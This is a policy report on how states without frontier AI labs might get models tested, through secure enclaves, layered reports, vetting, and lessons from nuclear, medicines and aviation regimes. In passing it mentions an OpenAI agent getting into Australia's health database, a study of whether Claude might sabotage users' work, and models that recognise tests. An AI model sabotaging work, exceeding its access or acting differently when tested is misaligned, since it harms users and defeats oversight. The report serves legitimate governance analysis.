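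An AI model has been tested inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Before the lab or the tester sends anything, the chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both check that it matches the software they expect. The lab then sends the model and the tester sends the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test only if both sides have approved the code, gives the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and then shuts down.

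AVERI used unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's institute used private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean setting. Because Singapore has no frontier lab, this experiment may be the most encouraging so far for the states that want assurance. The supervisor's colleagues could write a few hundred fraud questions in the national language and send them in the same way, and no one would have to vet them for the risk that they might steal the model.

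The trial still required much trust in Google. An enclave protects its users unless the chip maker and the company that runs the computer work together against them. Google ran the computer and owned the model. Its services also checked the chip's signature, which Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge as a weakness. Some of Google's code was too difficult to open for inspection, but AVERI accepted the arrangement. An international body could reduce this dependence by renting the enclave from a company that doesn't own the model. It would still have to trust the chip maker and take the lab's word that the model in the enclave was the one on sale.

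Size is another obstacle. The trial ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many machines working together. It was still much more advanced than a 2024 experiment by AISI and Anthropic, which used GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of data. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure testing of this kind was one to four years away, and warned that nobody knew how well existing chips would resist a determined attack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes hardware that could prove that a test ran on the right model, or that a lab ran certain tests at regular intervals during training.

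Encryption required little extra computing. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. An international body could help a lot with both by negotiating one contract with each lab and having one group of engineers check the code, so the 155 governments that have no institute wouldn't each have to do this work.

An enclave hides the questions from the lab but not from the model, which may still recognise a test. In principle, the tester's code could examine the model's internal signals inside the enclave, but the November trial collected only the model's answers.

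### Reports in two parts

Whatever kind of access testers have, they will learn things they shouldn't publish. They can put their conclusions in a public report and the dangerous or commercially sensitive details in a restricted one. METR took this approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the companies which confidential facts it could disclose, and then published its overall findings. The companies had no right to veto publication.

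METR was open about the compromises it made. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the disclosures without the public knowing. The companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned the redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR says it depends on good relations with the labs. An international body with secure funding and a permanent agreement could criticise them more openly.

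Testers can disagree with a lab in public and keep working with it. METR received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. But that analysis relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

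Governments have been less open. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework on 3 August 2026 without releasing the document or the measures it uses (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A foreign supervisor who hears that a model did well in American tests therefore can't find out what counted as doing well.

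An international body would probably need three layers of reporting: results for the public, practical instructions for bank supervisors and similar authorities, and the working method of attack for only the lab and a few testers. A state outside that small group has to trust that the restricted evidence supports the public results. The body could make this easier by letting reviewers from a rotating set of countries read that evidence and say publicly whether the results summarize it fairly.

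### Who would pass the vetting?

Hurel and colleagues recommend screening staff, tying some access to security clearances, and assessing an evaluator's own security before granting it access. These precautions are sensible, but together they favour countries that already have trusted clearance systems, secure buildings and friendly relations with Washington. A government with three testers in a shared office would fail these checks, although its people may need the results most. Participants in a May 2026 RUSI discussion of the framework asked for wider participation beyond Western institutions, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*.

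Some testers would be refused access because of their nationality, as all foreign nationals were under the American order in June. The international body could screen people individually under published rules, but the host state would still have to accept its decisions. It is hard to imagine the United States letting citizens of every UN member state test Mythos without its safeguards.

The body can avoid much of this problem by matching the vetting to the task. Somebody who checks whether a model writes scam messages in Kiswahili needs only the ordinary product, or perhaps a week's early access to it, so a light background check should be enough. The strictest vetting should apply only to people who work with unguarded models, with a model's internals or with weapons tests. Enclaves can further reduce the vetting needed, because a tester who never receives the model can't steal it. Demanding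 the highest clearance for everything would needlessly exclude most of the body's members.

Secondment would let some people from poorer countries do even the most sensitive work. They could use the body's secure rooms and equipment, so their home institutes wouldn't need their own. But Kenya, for example, could lend its two best testers and never get them back, because a lab hires them or they decide to stay in Geneva. The body should pay for replacements while testers are away, and for posts at home when they return. It should also reserve places for states without institutes, or a team of 20 will soon consist mostly of Britons, Singaporeans and Canadians.

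Regional teams, like those a fund might pay for, would reach more countries. An East African team would need only one secure office, one group of vetted staff and one contract with the labs. The Network, which includes Kenya, would be a natural place to start. Its members met industry leaders in Seoul in July 2026, the month they completed their first guide to best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya's smaller neighbours might object to depending on it, as Kenya does to depending on the UK, so they should have staff on the team and a say in what it tests.

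Both solutions create a conflict of loyalty. Suppose a Kenyan on the central team learns that a new model can break into the payment software that Kenyan banks use, and the lab needs three weeks to fix the flaw. The tester has promised to keep the finding secret, but the Kenyan government would want to know immediately. Without a rule for this, some testers will break their promise and others will keep it while their country's banks are exposed to theft. The body should be able to warn every affected regulator at the same time, without describing the attack, and the labs should have to agree to this before any testers arrive.

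## What do international bodies for nuclear energy, medicines and aviation show?

Foreign testers have worked inside secretive industries before. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have visited nuclear plants for more than sixty years. The World Health Organization (WHO) reviews medicines for governments that can't do it alone, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states supervise their airlines. In 2020, the COVAX scheme tried to guarantee poor countries a fair share of Covid-19 vaccines, but it fell far short in its first year. Ho and colleagues used the IAEA, ICAO and Gavi (the vaccine alliance that managed COVAX's money) as models for AI institutions, but WHO's medicines programme is closer to what the supervisor with five banks needs.

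### Nuclear technology in return for inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA check that they comply. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states also promise to negotiate on disarmament.

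The checks are called safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They count fuel rods, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. These methods suit uranium because inspectors can weigh it and nobody can send it electronically.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For many others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. That difference dates from 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency then got wider powers to look for hidden activity, but only in states that accept them.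 AI testers could be fooled in the same way if they see only the model a lab chooses to show them.

Safeguards also stop working when a government stops cooperating. Lederer (2026) reports in *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* that North Korea's weapons programme is growing without any IAEA oversight. Inspectors had to leave Iran after its nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025. They inspect the Russian-supplied power plant at Bushehr, but in October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking for them to return to the country's other sites.

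The technology half of the bargain is fairly small. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme helped 151 countries and territories in 2024, including 36 of the least developed. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) puts the programme's resources that year at €135.4 million, up from €78.9 million in 2015. The 2024 figure is a little under a fifth of the €724.1 million the IAEA received in total, and comes to about €900,000 for each country or territory. AI security institutes have an average budget of $10 million, so €900,000 would cover about a tenth of one institute's budget.

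Most of the money comes from a fund to which members contribute voluntarily, although the agency suggests a share for each. In 2024, 111 of the 177 members paid their full share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Cameroon paid more than five times its share of €11,520, while New Zealand paid none of its €285,120. The fund still reached 95% of its target, mainly because the largest contributors paid.

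The help is useful, but a country is much more likely to get help with radiotherapy than with a reactor. The EU (2026) told the agency's board in June that the programme had spent the most on health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security.

Developing countries want more from the agency. At the same meeting, the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing states, called the transfer of nuclear technology its "main statutory function". Payments to the fund had reached 99.6% of the target in 2025, but the programme's total new resources had fallen, and more countries were sharing them. The bloc also objected to making nuclear security a condition of cooperation projects. An AI body would probably face the same objection if it required every member to have secure offices before taking part in testing.

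Export controls are an older grievance. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and agrees on what they may sell and on what terms. Many treaty members outside the group see it as a private club that narrows their rights under Article IV. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never signed the treaty, from some of its rules. This let India buy nuclear technology without accepting the obligations that other countries had taken on to get it. Suppliers do have a good reason for controls, since Iraq and Libya both built secret programmes partly with equipment bought abroad.

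Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no amount of help and no deadline, and it gives no one the job of deciding whether a supplier has done enough. A similar agreement on AI would be more useful to states without labs if it included a measurable commitment, such as ten days of testing in a named language.

A deeper flaw in the comparison with AI is that nuclear safeguards mainly check countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states let the IAEA inspect only civilian sites that they choose to offer, and it inspects few of those. States without frontier labs want roughly the opposite, which is to check the countries that have them. The IAEA's record therefore shows that many weaker states will accept inspection in return for benefits, but not that the most powerful states will.

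Belfield defends the nuclear comparison by counting suppliers. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips should therefore be easier to control than nuclear equipment. But a model made with those chips is a file that someone can copy, and its owner can change it overnight. Testing a model can also reveal more dangerous information than a nuclear inspection, because inspectors can confirm how much uranium a plant holds without learning how to build a bomb, while a tester who confirms that a model can break into a bank may well have a working attack.

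The United States and China are responsible for 45% of the agency's annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to an opinion article republished by nuclear-news, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 Grossi said that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless large payments arrived soon. Members lose their vote only when they are more than two years behind. An AI body that divided its costs the same way would depend on the two main host states, whose labs it was supposed to examine, for nearly half its money.

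### One review, many buyers

WHO's prequalification programme started in 1987, when the UN children's agency, UNICEF, needed to know which vaccines were fit to buy. It now covers medicines, diagnostic tests, mosquito nets and several other kinds of product. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) estimates that 70% of countries have regulators too weak to oversee medicines and vaccines effectively.

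Suppose a company in India makes a generic HIV drug. It applies to WHO with a file of data. Assessors from several countries review the data, inspectors visit the factory, and a laboratory may test samples. If the drug passes, WHO adds it to a public list and publishes summaries of its findings. UN agencies, other large buyers and health ministries that have no laboratory can then order the drug. WHO continues to inspect the factory and deals with complaints and recalls.

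WHO can't license or ban a drug, but companies apply for listing because international buyers spend billions of dollars a year on listed products. More than 1,700 products were on the list at the end of 2025, and manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries made over 40% of the medicines and half of the vaccines. So the programme has also helped companies in these countries sell their products, which might reassure governments that see safety standards as a way to keep their companies out of the market.

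Each country's regulator is still responsible for deciding whether to allow a drug, but it can use another authority's work, a practice regulators call reliance. With the manufacturer's consent, WHO gives the national regulator its full assessment and inspection reports, and the regulator decides whether the product suits local conditions. WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) reports that regulators granted 198 new registrations through this and similar procedures in 2025, counting a product once for each country that registered it. Zambia approved lenacapavir, a new drug that prevents HIV, in 12 working days, and Zimbabwe approved it in 18.

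WHO relies on other regulators too. It listed the first lenacapavir products in 36 days, using a shortened procedure that drew on a trusted authority's earlier review. For years WHO trusted a group of "stringent" regulators, mostly from rich countries, but since 2022 it has been replacing them with a list of regulators whose performance it has evaluated. By the end of 2025 the new list included 41 authorities in 38 countries, including Indonesia's.

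AI testing could benefit from a similar list. American officials choose their "trusted partners" by unpublished criteria, whereas a medicines regulator can look up what WHO expects and work towards it. If an international body assessed AI institutes in the same way, Kenya's might qualify to test safeguards in Kiswahili long before it could test for biological weapons risks. Other governments would then know which of its findings they could use.

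Relying on a foreign review has limits even in medicine. An antivenom that works against one region's snakes may be useless against another's, so WHO assesses these products separately for each region. By the end of 2025, it had recommended three products from 16 applications for sub-Saharan Africa. An AI model's safeguards similarly vary between languages, though nobody has mapped AI failures as well as the ranges of snakes.

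The programme costs little compared with what it protects. More than 500 manufacturers have paid $144 million in fees since 2017, about $16 million a year. The rest comes from WHO's regular budget and donors such as the Gates Foundation, Gavi and the Global Fund. By comparison, Britain's AI institute alone had $65 million in 2025. Fees give WHO some reason to please the companies it examines, but much of the programme's money comes from donors and buyers, who would be the first to suffer if it approved bad drugs.

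Two assessments that WHO describes as independent, from 2019 and 2023, estimated that its prequalification programme saves $30 to $40 for every dollar spent. Reviews by the Global Health Technologies Coalition (GHTC), which campaigns for research into neglected diseases, are more critical of how the programme runs. GHTC's *WHO prequalification process scorecard* found that the programme met 45 of its 62 performance targets in 2023. *Navigating complexity to improve global access*, also from GHTC, adds that a product must appear in WHO's guidelines before it can be listed, yet the guidelines have sometimes come out after the listing. Outsiders have a poor understanding of how the guideline and listing processes fit together.

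Aid cuts then hit the programme in 2025, and WHO's regulation department lost 35 experienced staff. This may have severely slowed WHO's responses when manufacturers change listed vaccines. WHO aims to give a first response within 90 days in 80% of cases, but it met that deadline in 72% of cases in 2024 and 27% in 2025.

The time WHO's programme takes should worry anyone who wants to copy it for AI, because labs change their products constantly. In 2025, a medicine took a median of 473 days to get from application to listing, and WHO's own part of the work took 175. At that pace, if Anthropic had applied on the day it released Fable 5, it could have expected an answer in late September 2027, but it released newer models within three months of Fable 5.

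The 36 days for lenacapavir are more encouraging. An AI body could build on a trusted institute's tests in the same way and add only what was missing. But WHO's shortened procedure works because the trusted regulator hands over its unredacted reports, and the White House hasn't even published its testing framework. A drug report, which may embarrass the manufacturer by listing impurities, is also safer to share than an AI test report that could help someone attack a bank.

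Prequalification would suit the banks' fraud screen better than the frontier model it runs on. Many countries buy similar screens, the vendors want customers, and testers don't need to see anything dangerous. An international body could test a screen in several languages, list the exact version and give each supervisor the full report. The vendor would have to keep that version available for, say, six months, and tell the body before changing it. Some vendors would refuse because their supplier may withdraw the model it uses sooner.

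### COVAX and the vaccine queue

COVAX had a reasonable rule for sharing vaccines, but the rule failed because other buyers secured supplies from manufacturers first. Gavi, WHO and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, launched COVAX in 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine had been approved. Countries would pool their orders across many candidate vaccines so that none had to rely on a single one. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer economies. COVAX would share out the first doses in proportion to population, until each participant had enough for 20% of its people. After that, countries at greater risk would get more.

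COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose, while rich countries were already giving boosters.

Rich countries had bought vaccines early. In May 2020, when COVAX was still being organised, Britain and the United States together ordered about 400 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine. Other wealthy governments made similar deals, often for several vaccines and for more doses than they had people. COVAX's fund for the poorer economies had raised about $2.4 billion by the end of that year, but by then it was too late to secure early deliveries.

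COVAX depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government held back most vaccine exports to protect its own people. COVAX had expected up to 90 million doses from the institute in March and April. Exports did not resume until November. The United States gave its own orders priority at American factories, and the EU required permission for exports.

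Donated doses eventually filled part of the gap, but many arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates. In December 2021 poorer countries turned down more than 100 million of them, mainly for that reason. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, which saved many lives but took two years longer than planned.

India's decision is hard to condemn, because few governments would export vaccines while their own hospitals were running out of oxygen. A contract with COVAX was unlikely to change that. An AI body should expect host states to act the same way in an emergency. The American order of June 2026 cut off every foreign user of two models at once, and a body whose testers relied on those models would have had to stop work.

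Any number of countries can share a test result, so rich countries can't buy up the supply as they did with vaccines. But time for testing models before release is scarce, and late testing is in some ways worse than late vaccination. A vaccine given a year late still gives some protection, but testers who receive a model after its release can no longer influence whether the lab releases it. Reports on a version the lab has already replaced are of little use, like donated vaccine doses that are about to expire.

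COVAX's experience suggests that an AI body should negotiate access before anyone knows which model will be dangerous. Once a lab has built a dangerous model, the host state has a strong reason to put its own agencies first. The agreement should specify dates as well as a fair share of testing time, and the body should have arrangements with labs in more than one host state. A host could still break the agreement, so the body would also need other useful work to do if that happened, such as testing open-weight models it has already downloaded.

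### Auditing governments

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each member state certifies its own aircraft, airlines and pilots. ICAO doesn't test aircraft itself, but it sets minimum standards, and other members accept a state's certificates as long as the state meets them. So a Kenyan airliner can land in Paris without French officials certifying it again.

This works only if every government does its job, and by the 1990s it was clear that some weren't. ICAO made its safety audits compulsory in 1999. Auditors look at a state's aviation laws, the staff and funding of its regulator, how it licenses airlines and pilots, whether it inspects them, and how quickly it fixes problems. They ask several hundred standard questions and score the state by the percentage of satisfactory answers. The score measures the quality of oversight, not the danger of flying. The world average rose from around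 60% in the early 2010s to nearly 70% a decade later.

When auditors find an immediate danger, ICAO can publish a warning, called a significant safety concern, about the state. For example, an audit of Thailand in January 2015 found serious weaknesses in how the country certified its airlines. Within months, Japan and South Korea were stopping Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published its warning in June, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's rating, which prevented its airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and checked its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

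ICAO had no power to ground Thai aircraft, but its findings mattered because airlines need permission to land in other countries, and those countries were willing to refuse it. The EU publishes a list of unsafe foreign airlines that it bans, and the American regulator rates foreign governments by ICAO's standards. Airlines therefore soon complain to their own government if its regulator is failing.

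A regulator can do well by international standards and still approve an unsafe product. The American regulator has usually done well by ICAO's standards, but it certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and many other countries did so before the United States. Their regulators had accepted American certificates for decades, but within days they decided they couldn't rely on the one for the 737 MAX.

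Aviation's rule for investigating accidents would also transfer well to AI. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft have a right to take part. Ethiopia led the inquiry into the second crash of an American-built 737 MAX and published a preliminary report in less than a month. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics database, the Australian government didn't hear about it for about three months. A similar rule for AI would let Barbados lead the investigation of an attack on a Barbadian bank and require the lab to hand over its logs. Barbados would need to borrow investigators, as small countries often do after air crashes, but it wouldn't need access to an unreleased model.

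ICAO's audits would be harder to copy for AI. Auditors can ask Thailand how it licenses airlines because every member has agreed to have a licensing system. The American executive order of June 2026 expressly creates no licences for AI, so auditors would have very little to examine. Countries like Thailand would also have to put pressure on Washington and Beijing, where the AI regulators that most need auditing are based. In aviation, the pressure came from richer countries. Thailand had to satisfy Japan and the United States, which had passengers that Thai airlines wanted.

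A ban is also easier to enforce against an aircraft than against an AI model. An airport can refuse to let an aircraft land, but people can reach a foreign model over the internet or download an open-weight one. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so a regulator has time to learn from accidents, but labs may replace a model before anyone has finished investigating what went wrong with it.

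### What the successes had in common

Nuclear safeguards, medicine prequalification and aviation audits have each worked fairly well for decades, though none has worked everywhere. They share several conditions that COVAX mostly lacked in 2021. The most important was that the party being examined gained something by agreeing, whereas a vaccine manufacturer could sell every dose it made to buyers other than COVAX.

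| Condition | Nuclear safeguards | Prequalification | Aviation audits | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those examined gain by agreeing | Nuclear trade and aid | Sales to UN agencies and governments | Permission to fly abroad | Labs can already sell almost everywhere |
| Everyone knows the standard in advance | Yes, from a treaty and agreements with each state | Yes, from published requirements | Yes, from ICAO's standards | Labs set their own, and the American threshold is secret |
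| The thing examined changes slowly | Over years | Over years, with reviews of changes | Over years | Sometimes within weeks |
| Enough skilled people can do the work | The agency has its own inspectors | WHO can draw on 41 listed regulators | ICAO has auditors, but many states lack staff | A few institutes and private firms |
| Examiners can share their findings safely | Mostly | Yes, with some trade secrets removed | Yes | Only in part |

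AI does badly in this table, but some gaps are easier to close than others. Governments could agree on a published standard for ordinary risks, such as fraud in a local language, even if the threshold for cyberattacks stays secret. Training more testers mainly takes money and time. Only some tests risk exposing dangerous knowledge, and reports in several layers can reduce that risk.

Keeping up with new versions is harder. No international body has had to inspect anything that changes as often as a frontier model, and the medicines programme fell behind with far fewer changes. An AI assurance body could test the most important versions fully and run quick repeat tests on the rest. The quick tests would sometimes lead it to the wrong conclusion, so it should clearly mark which results rely on them.

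The most serious gap is that frontier labs lack an incentive to let these states test their models. Thailand reformed its regulator to keep its airlines flying, and drug companies let inspectors into their factories to win orders. A frontier lab can sell to the five banks today without letting anyone from their country test its model. That will probably remain true until enough customers make testing a condition of buying.

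## What leverage and alternatives do states without labs have?

Testing by outsiders currently adds to a frontier lab's risk without increasing its sales. The host state, which has to permit the testing, has even less reason to agree. States without labs can try to change these incentives or depend less on the labs.

### What each side weighs up

Sharing access pays when

M + R > pD + C

M is the value of market access, meaning the sales lost by refusing. R is the value of other states' cooperation, such as help enforcing export controls. On the other side, p is the chance that testing causes a leak, D is the damage from a leak, and C is the advantage given up by sharing. The lab and the host state each estimate these values for themselves, and either can refuse.

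Suppose the five banks together pay a lab $5 million a year. Testers from their state have a 1% chance of leaking something that would do $1 billion of damage, so the expected damage, pD, is $10 million. The lab puts C at $20 million and doesn't care about the state's cooperation. It would risk $30 million to keep $5 million, so it refuses.

Suppose 100 such states, which together spend $500 million, agree to buy only from labs that accept testing. If each state sends its own testers, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). That makes pD about $634 million, and the lab refuses again. If the states share one team with a 2% chance of a leak, pD + C falls to $40 million and the lab should agree. The states therefore need to share testers as well as buy as a group.

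The lab also has to believe the threat. If it sees only a 5% chance that the coalition would stop buying, M is worth $25 million and the lab still refuses. It has to put the chance above 8%, and convincing it may be hard because it knows that the banks use its model every day.

Proposals for an international body would change different terms in the inequality. Secure rooms and enclaves reduce p, and reports in several layers reduce D. Conditions on sales raise M, while supplies of chips or minerals and promises of restraint are meant to raise R. A rival model would reduce C, because a lead is worth less when others are catching up.

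The inequality has limits. If American officials think a leaked model could shut down a power grid, no realistic amount of business from banks will change their minds. States may then do better to ask for less access, such as testing only the version on sale, than to offer more in return.

### Using the market

A state that hosts no frontier lab can't regulate how a model is created, but its market gives it some control over how companies deploy the model and what they must demonstrate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes this kind of power. The EU, for example, has about 450 million people, and its AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold there wherever the lab is based. The EU AI Office's testing powers depend on labs wanting European customers.

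European companies need the models, though, so a ban would hurt both sides. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, write that a state cut off from advanced AI loses productivity and a defence against cyberattacks. They add that American labs depend somewhat on foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign customers despite the company's strong commercial interest in keeping them. Europe's market gives the EU more influence over the labs than over the US government.

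Macron's proposal would make access to markets depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, the declaration that governments and companies signed in November. That condition would currently be weak. The companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed on no shared limits for risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Anthropic and OpenAI have already signed, so they could keep selling without doing anything new. The condition would mainly affect Google, Meta and the Chinese labs, and few governments seem likely to ban Google's models because the company hasn't signed.

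A better condition would require a specific test. For example, a lab that wanted to sell to banks would have to give a recognised team ten days to test the version on sale and let the team publish the results. If one small country demanded this, the lab would probably stop selling there. The EU could demand it, and other countries could then use the published results.

Mottley proposes a way for buyers to leave the market. According to allAfrica, she wants buyers' right to tell the lab "that's it. No more" to be a condition of sale. Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that American lawmakers proposed a different kind of kill switch in July 2026, which would let their own government quickly order dangerous AI tools shut off. Under the American proposal, Barbados could lose a service without having requested the shutdown.

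Barbados could introduce much of Mottley's version on its own. Its bank supervisor could tell banks to sign only contracts that let them stop using a model immediately without a penalty. It could also require banks to keep their records in a form that another product can read, and to practise working without the model. These rules would not require a foreign tester or secret information.

A right to leave also makes the banks' threat to leave more believable, but only if they have an alternative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that countries aim for enough choice, portability and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination, without trying to produce everything themselves. For a small bank, that may mean having a cheaper model it has already tried.

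Joint purchasing could give small states more influence than any of them has alone. Ten neighbouring states with five banks each could hold one tender for all 50. They could ask for testing in named languages, incident warnings and six months' notice before a lab withdraws a model. A lab that refused would lose the contract to a competitor, so the states wouldn't have to threaten to do without AI.

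Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, an alternative to American and Chinese technology, would be viable only if a coalition agreed on standards for buying and using it. A lab could break up a buying coalition by offering one member a discount, so members would have to commit to buying together for several years. They should also invite bids from companies in more than one host state, since the US government can give every American lab the same order.

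### Chips, minerals and promises

The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers need to print the most advanced chips. If any state without a frontier lab can gain power over the United States by controlling a supply, the Netherlands should be able to. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls ASML a geopolitical bargaining chip. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) suggests that countries in the AI supply chain can have leverage far beyond their usual diplomatic weight.

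The best evidence is less encouraging. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about talks between 2022 and 2024, when the United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling some of its older machines to China. The Dutch agreed to controls they would not have introduced so soon without American pressure. When those controls left out some machines, the United States extended its own rules to cover them.

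The United States could also have used a stronger rule that controls foreign goods made with American technology. None of the former American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation made them hesitate to use it. ASML gets the light source for its best machines from its subsidiary in San Diego, so a fight over supplies would have hurt the Dutch badly too.

Dylan concludes that to have real leverage, a state needs a supply that the stronger country can't easily replace, a threat that would hurt that country more than it hurts the state making it, and the ability to withstand retaliation. The Netherlands had the first and probably lacked the other two. This is only one case, and former American officials may be reluctant to admit that a small ally worried them. Even so, a government is unlikely to endanger its most important company to get ten days of testing.

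The officials held back because the Biden administration valued its alliances. Their restraint reflected R, which depended on who was president. In September 2026 the White House asked labs to keep new models from British testers, so it evidently valued at least one ally's cooperation less.

Minerals have similar problems as a source of leverage. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region controls over 65% of the world market. The Democratic Republic of Congo, South Africa and Chile are among the countries that supply raw materials. But *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, says the power comes from a near-monopoly on refining, which a government can use by withholding export licences. A country that sends its ore abroad for refining has much less control.

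A country with cheap energy can offer to host data centres, as Kenya is doing with its geothermal power. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and agreed with the United States on a framework for a huge data-centre campus. The UAE still had to accept American export conditions and limits on working with China. It may have more bargaining power once the buildings are finished, since nobody can move them, but it will keep needing new American chips.

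Data gives states less leverage, but even a poor country has some data to offer. Labs can get most of their training text from the internet, but expert-checked examples are scarce and expensive. A government could offer a lab a few thousand carefully checked questions in its national language in return for early results. The government should keep a second set private for testing.

Some states can also bargain with the United States and China at once. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls them "technological swing states", whose influence comes from working with both countries without committing to either. The UAE's experience shows how an American deal can end this influence by limiting what the partner may do with China.

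States could also offer restraint in return for benefits, as in the nuclear bargain. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading state could share the gains from AI with states that agree not to pursue risky projects. But the supervisor's country was never going to build a frontier model, so its promise not to build one is worthless. Dennis and colleagues also cite models of technology races in which sharing technology makes the race worse by bringing a lagging state close enough to compete. Sharing test results should carry less of this risk.

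Small states can make more modest promises that they could actually break, such as to stop chip smuggling, close servers that criminals use, and protect the information testers give them. It isn't clear how much a host state would give in return. Belfield acknowledges that the Global South's bargaining power needs further research.

| Lever | What it changes | Can a small state use it alone? | Main weakness |
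|---|---|---|---|
| EU market rules | Raises M | No | The host state can overrule the lab |
| Macron's condition | Raises M | No, it needs a large market | Signing costs little unless the condition includes a test |
| Mottley's shut-off right | Makes a threat to leave believable | Yes, for its own banks and public services | Users need a replacement |
| Joint purchasing | Raises M | No, but a few neighbours could start | A lab can tempt members to leave |
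| Chips and minerals | Raises R | Only if it controls a vital supply | The host state can retaliate |
| Energy and data | Raises R | Yes, for modest favours | Other countries can often offer the same |
| Restraint | Raises R | Only if it has something to give up | Most small states could never build a frontier model |

### Open models and regional institutes

States can also try to manage without the labs' cooperation, but however they do it, criminals can still use a frontier model against a country that has never bought it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a state could lose access to the best models for its own defence while attackers keep models nearly as good.

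Open-weight models are the easiest alternative to start with. In its November brief, the UN panel listed three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, adapting open models and building new ones. It thinks a country can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at a few million dollars per model. Testers can examine an open model's internals without permission, repeat a test as often as they like, and keep the exact version they tested. A foreign government cannot remotely switch off a copy running on the country's own computers.

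Open models have also become quite capable. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 finished the 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it six or seven times. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test with 41 recent software flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found those models less capable.

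Testing Kimi K3 at home would help the supervisor understand one real threat, because criminals can download the same model and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The banks could also use an open model to sort security alerts, review code and decide what to patch first. But the supervisor would still need Britain's findings or a warning from the lab to learn what a closed model could do to the banks, and closed models were clearly more dangerous in July.

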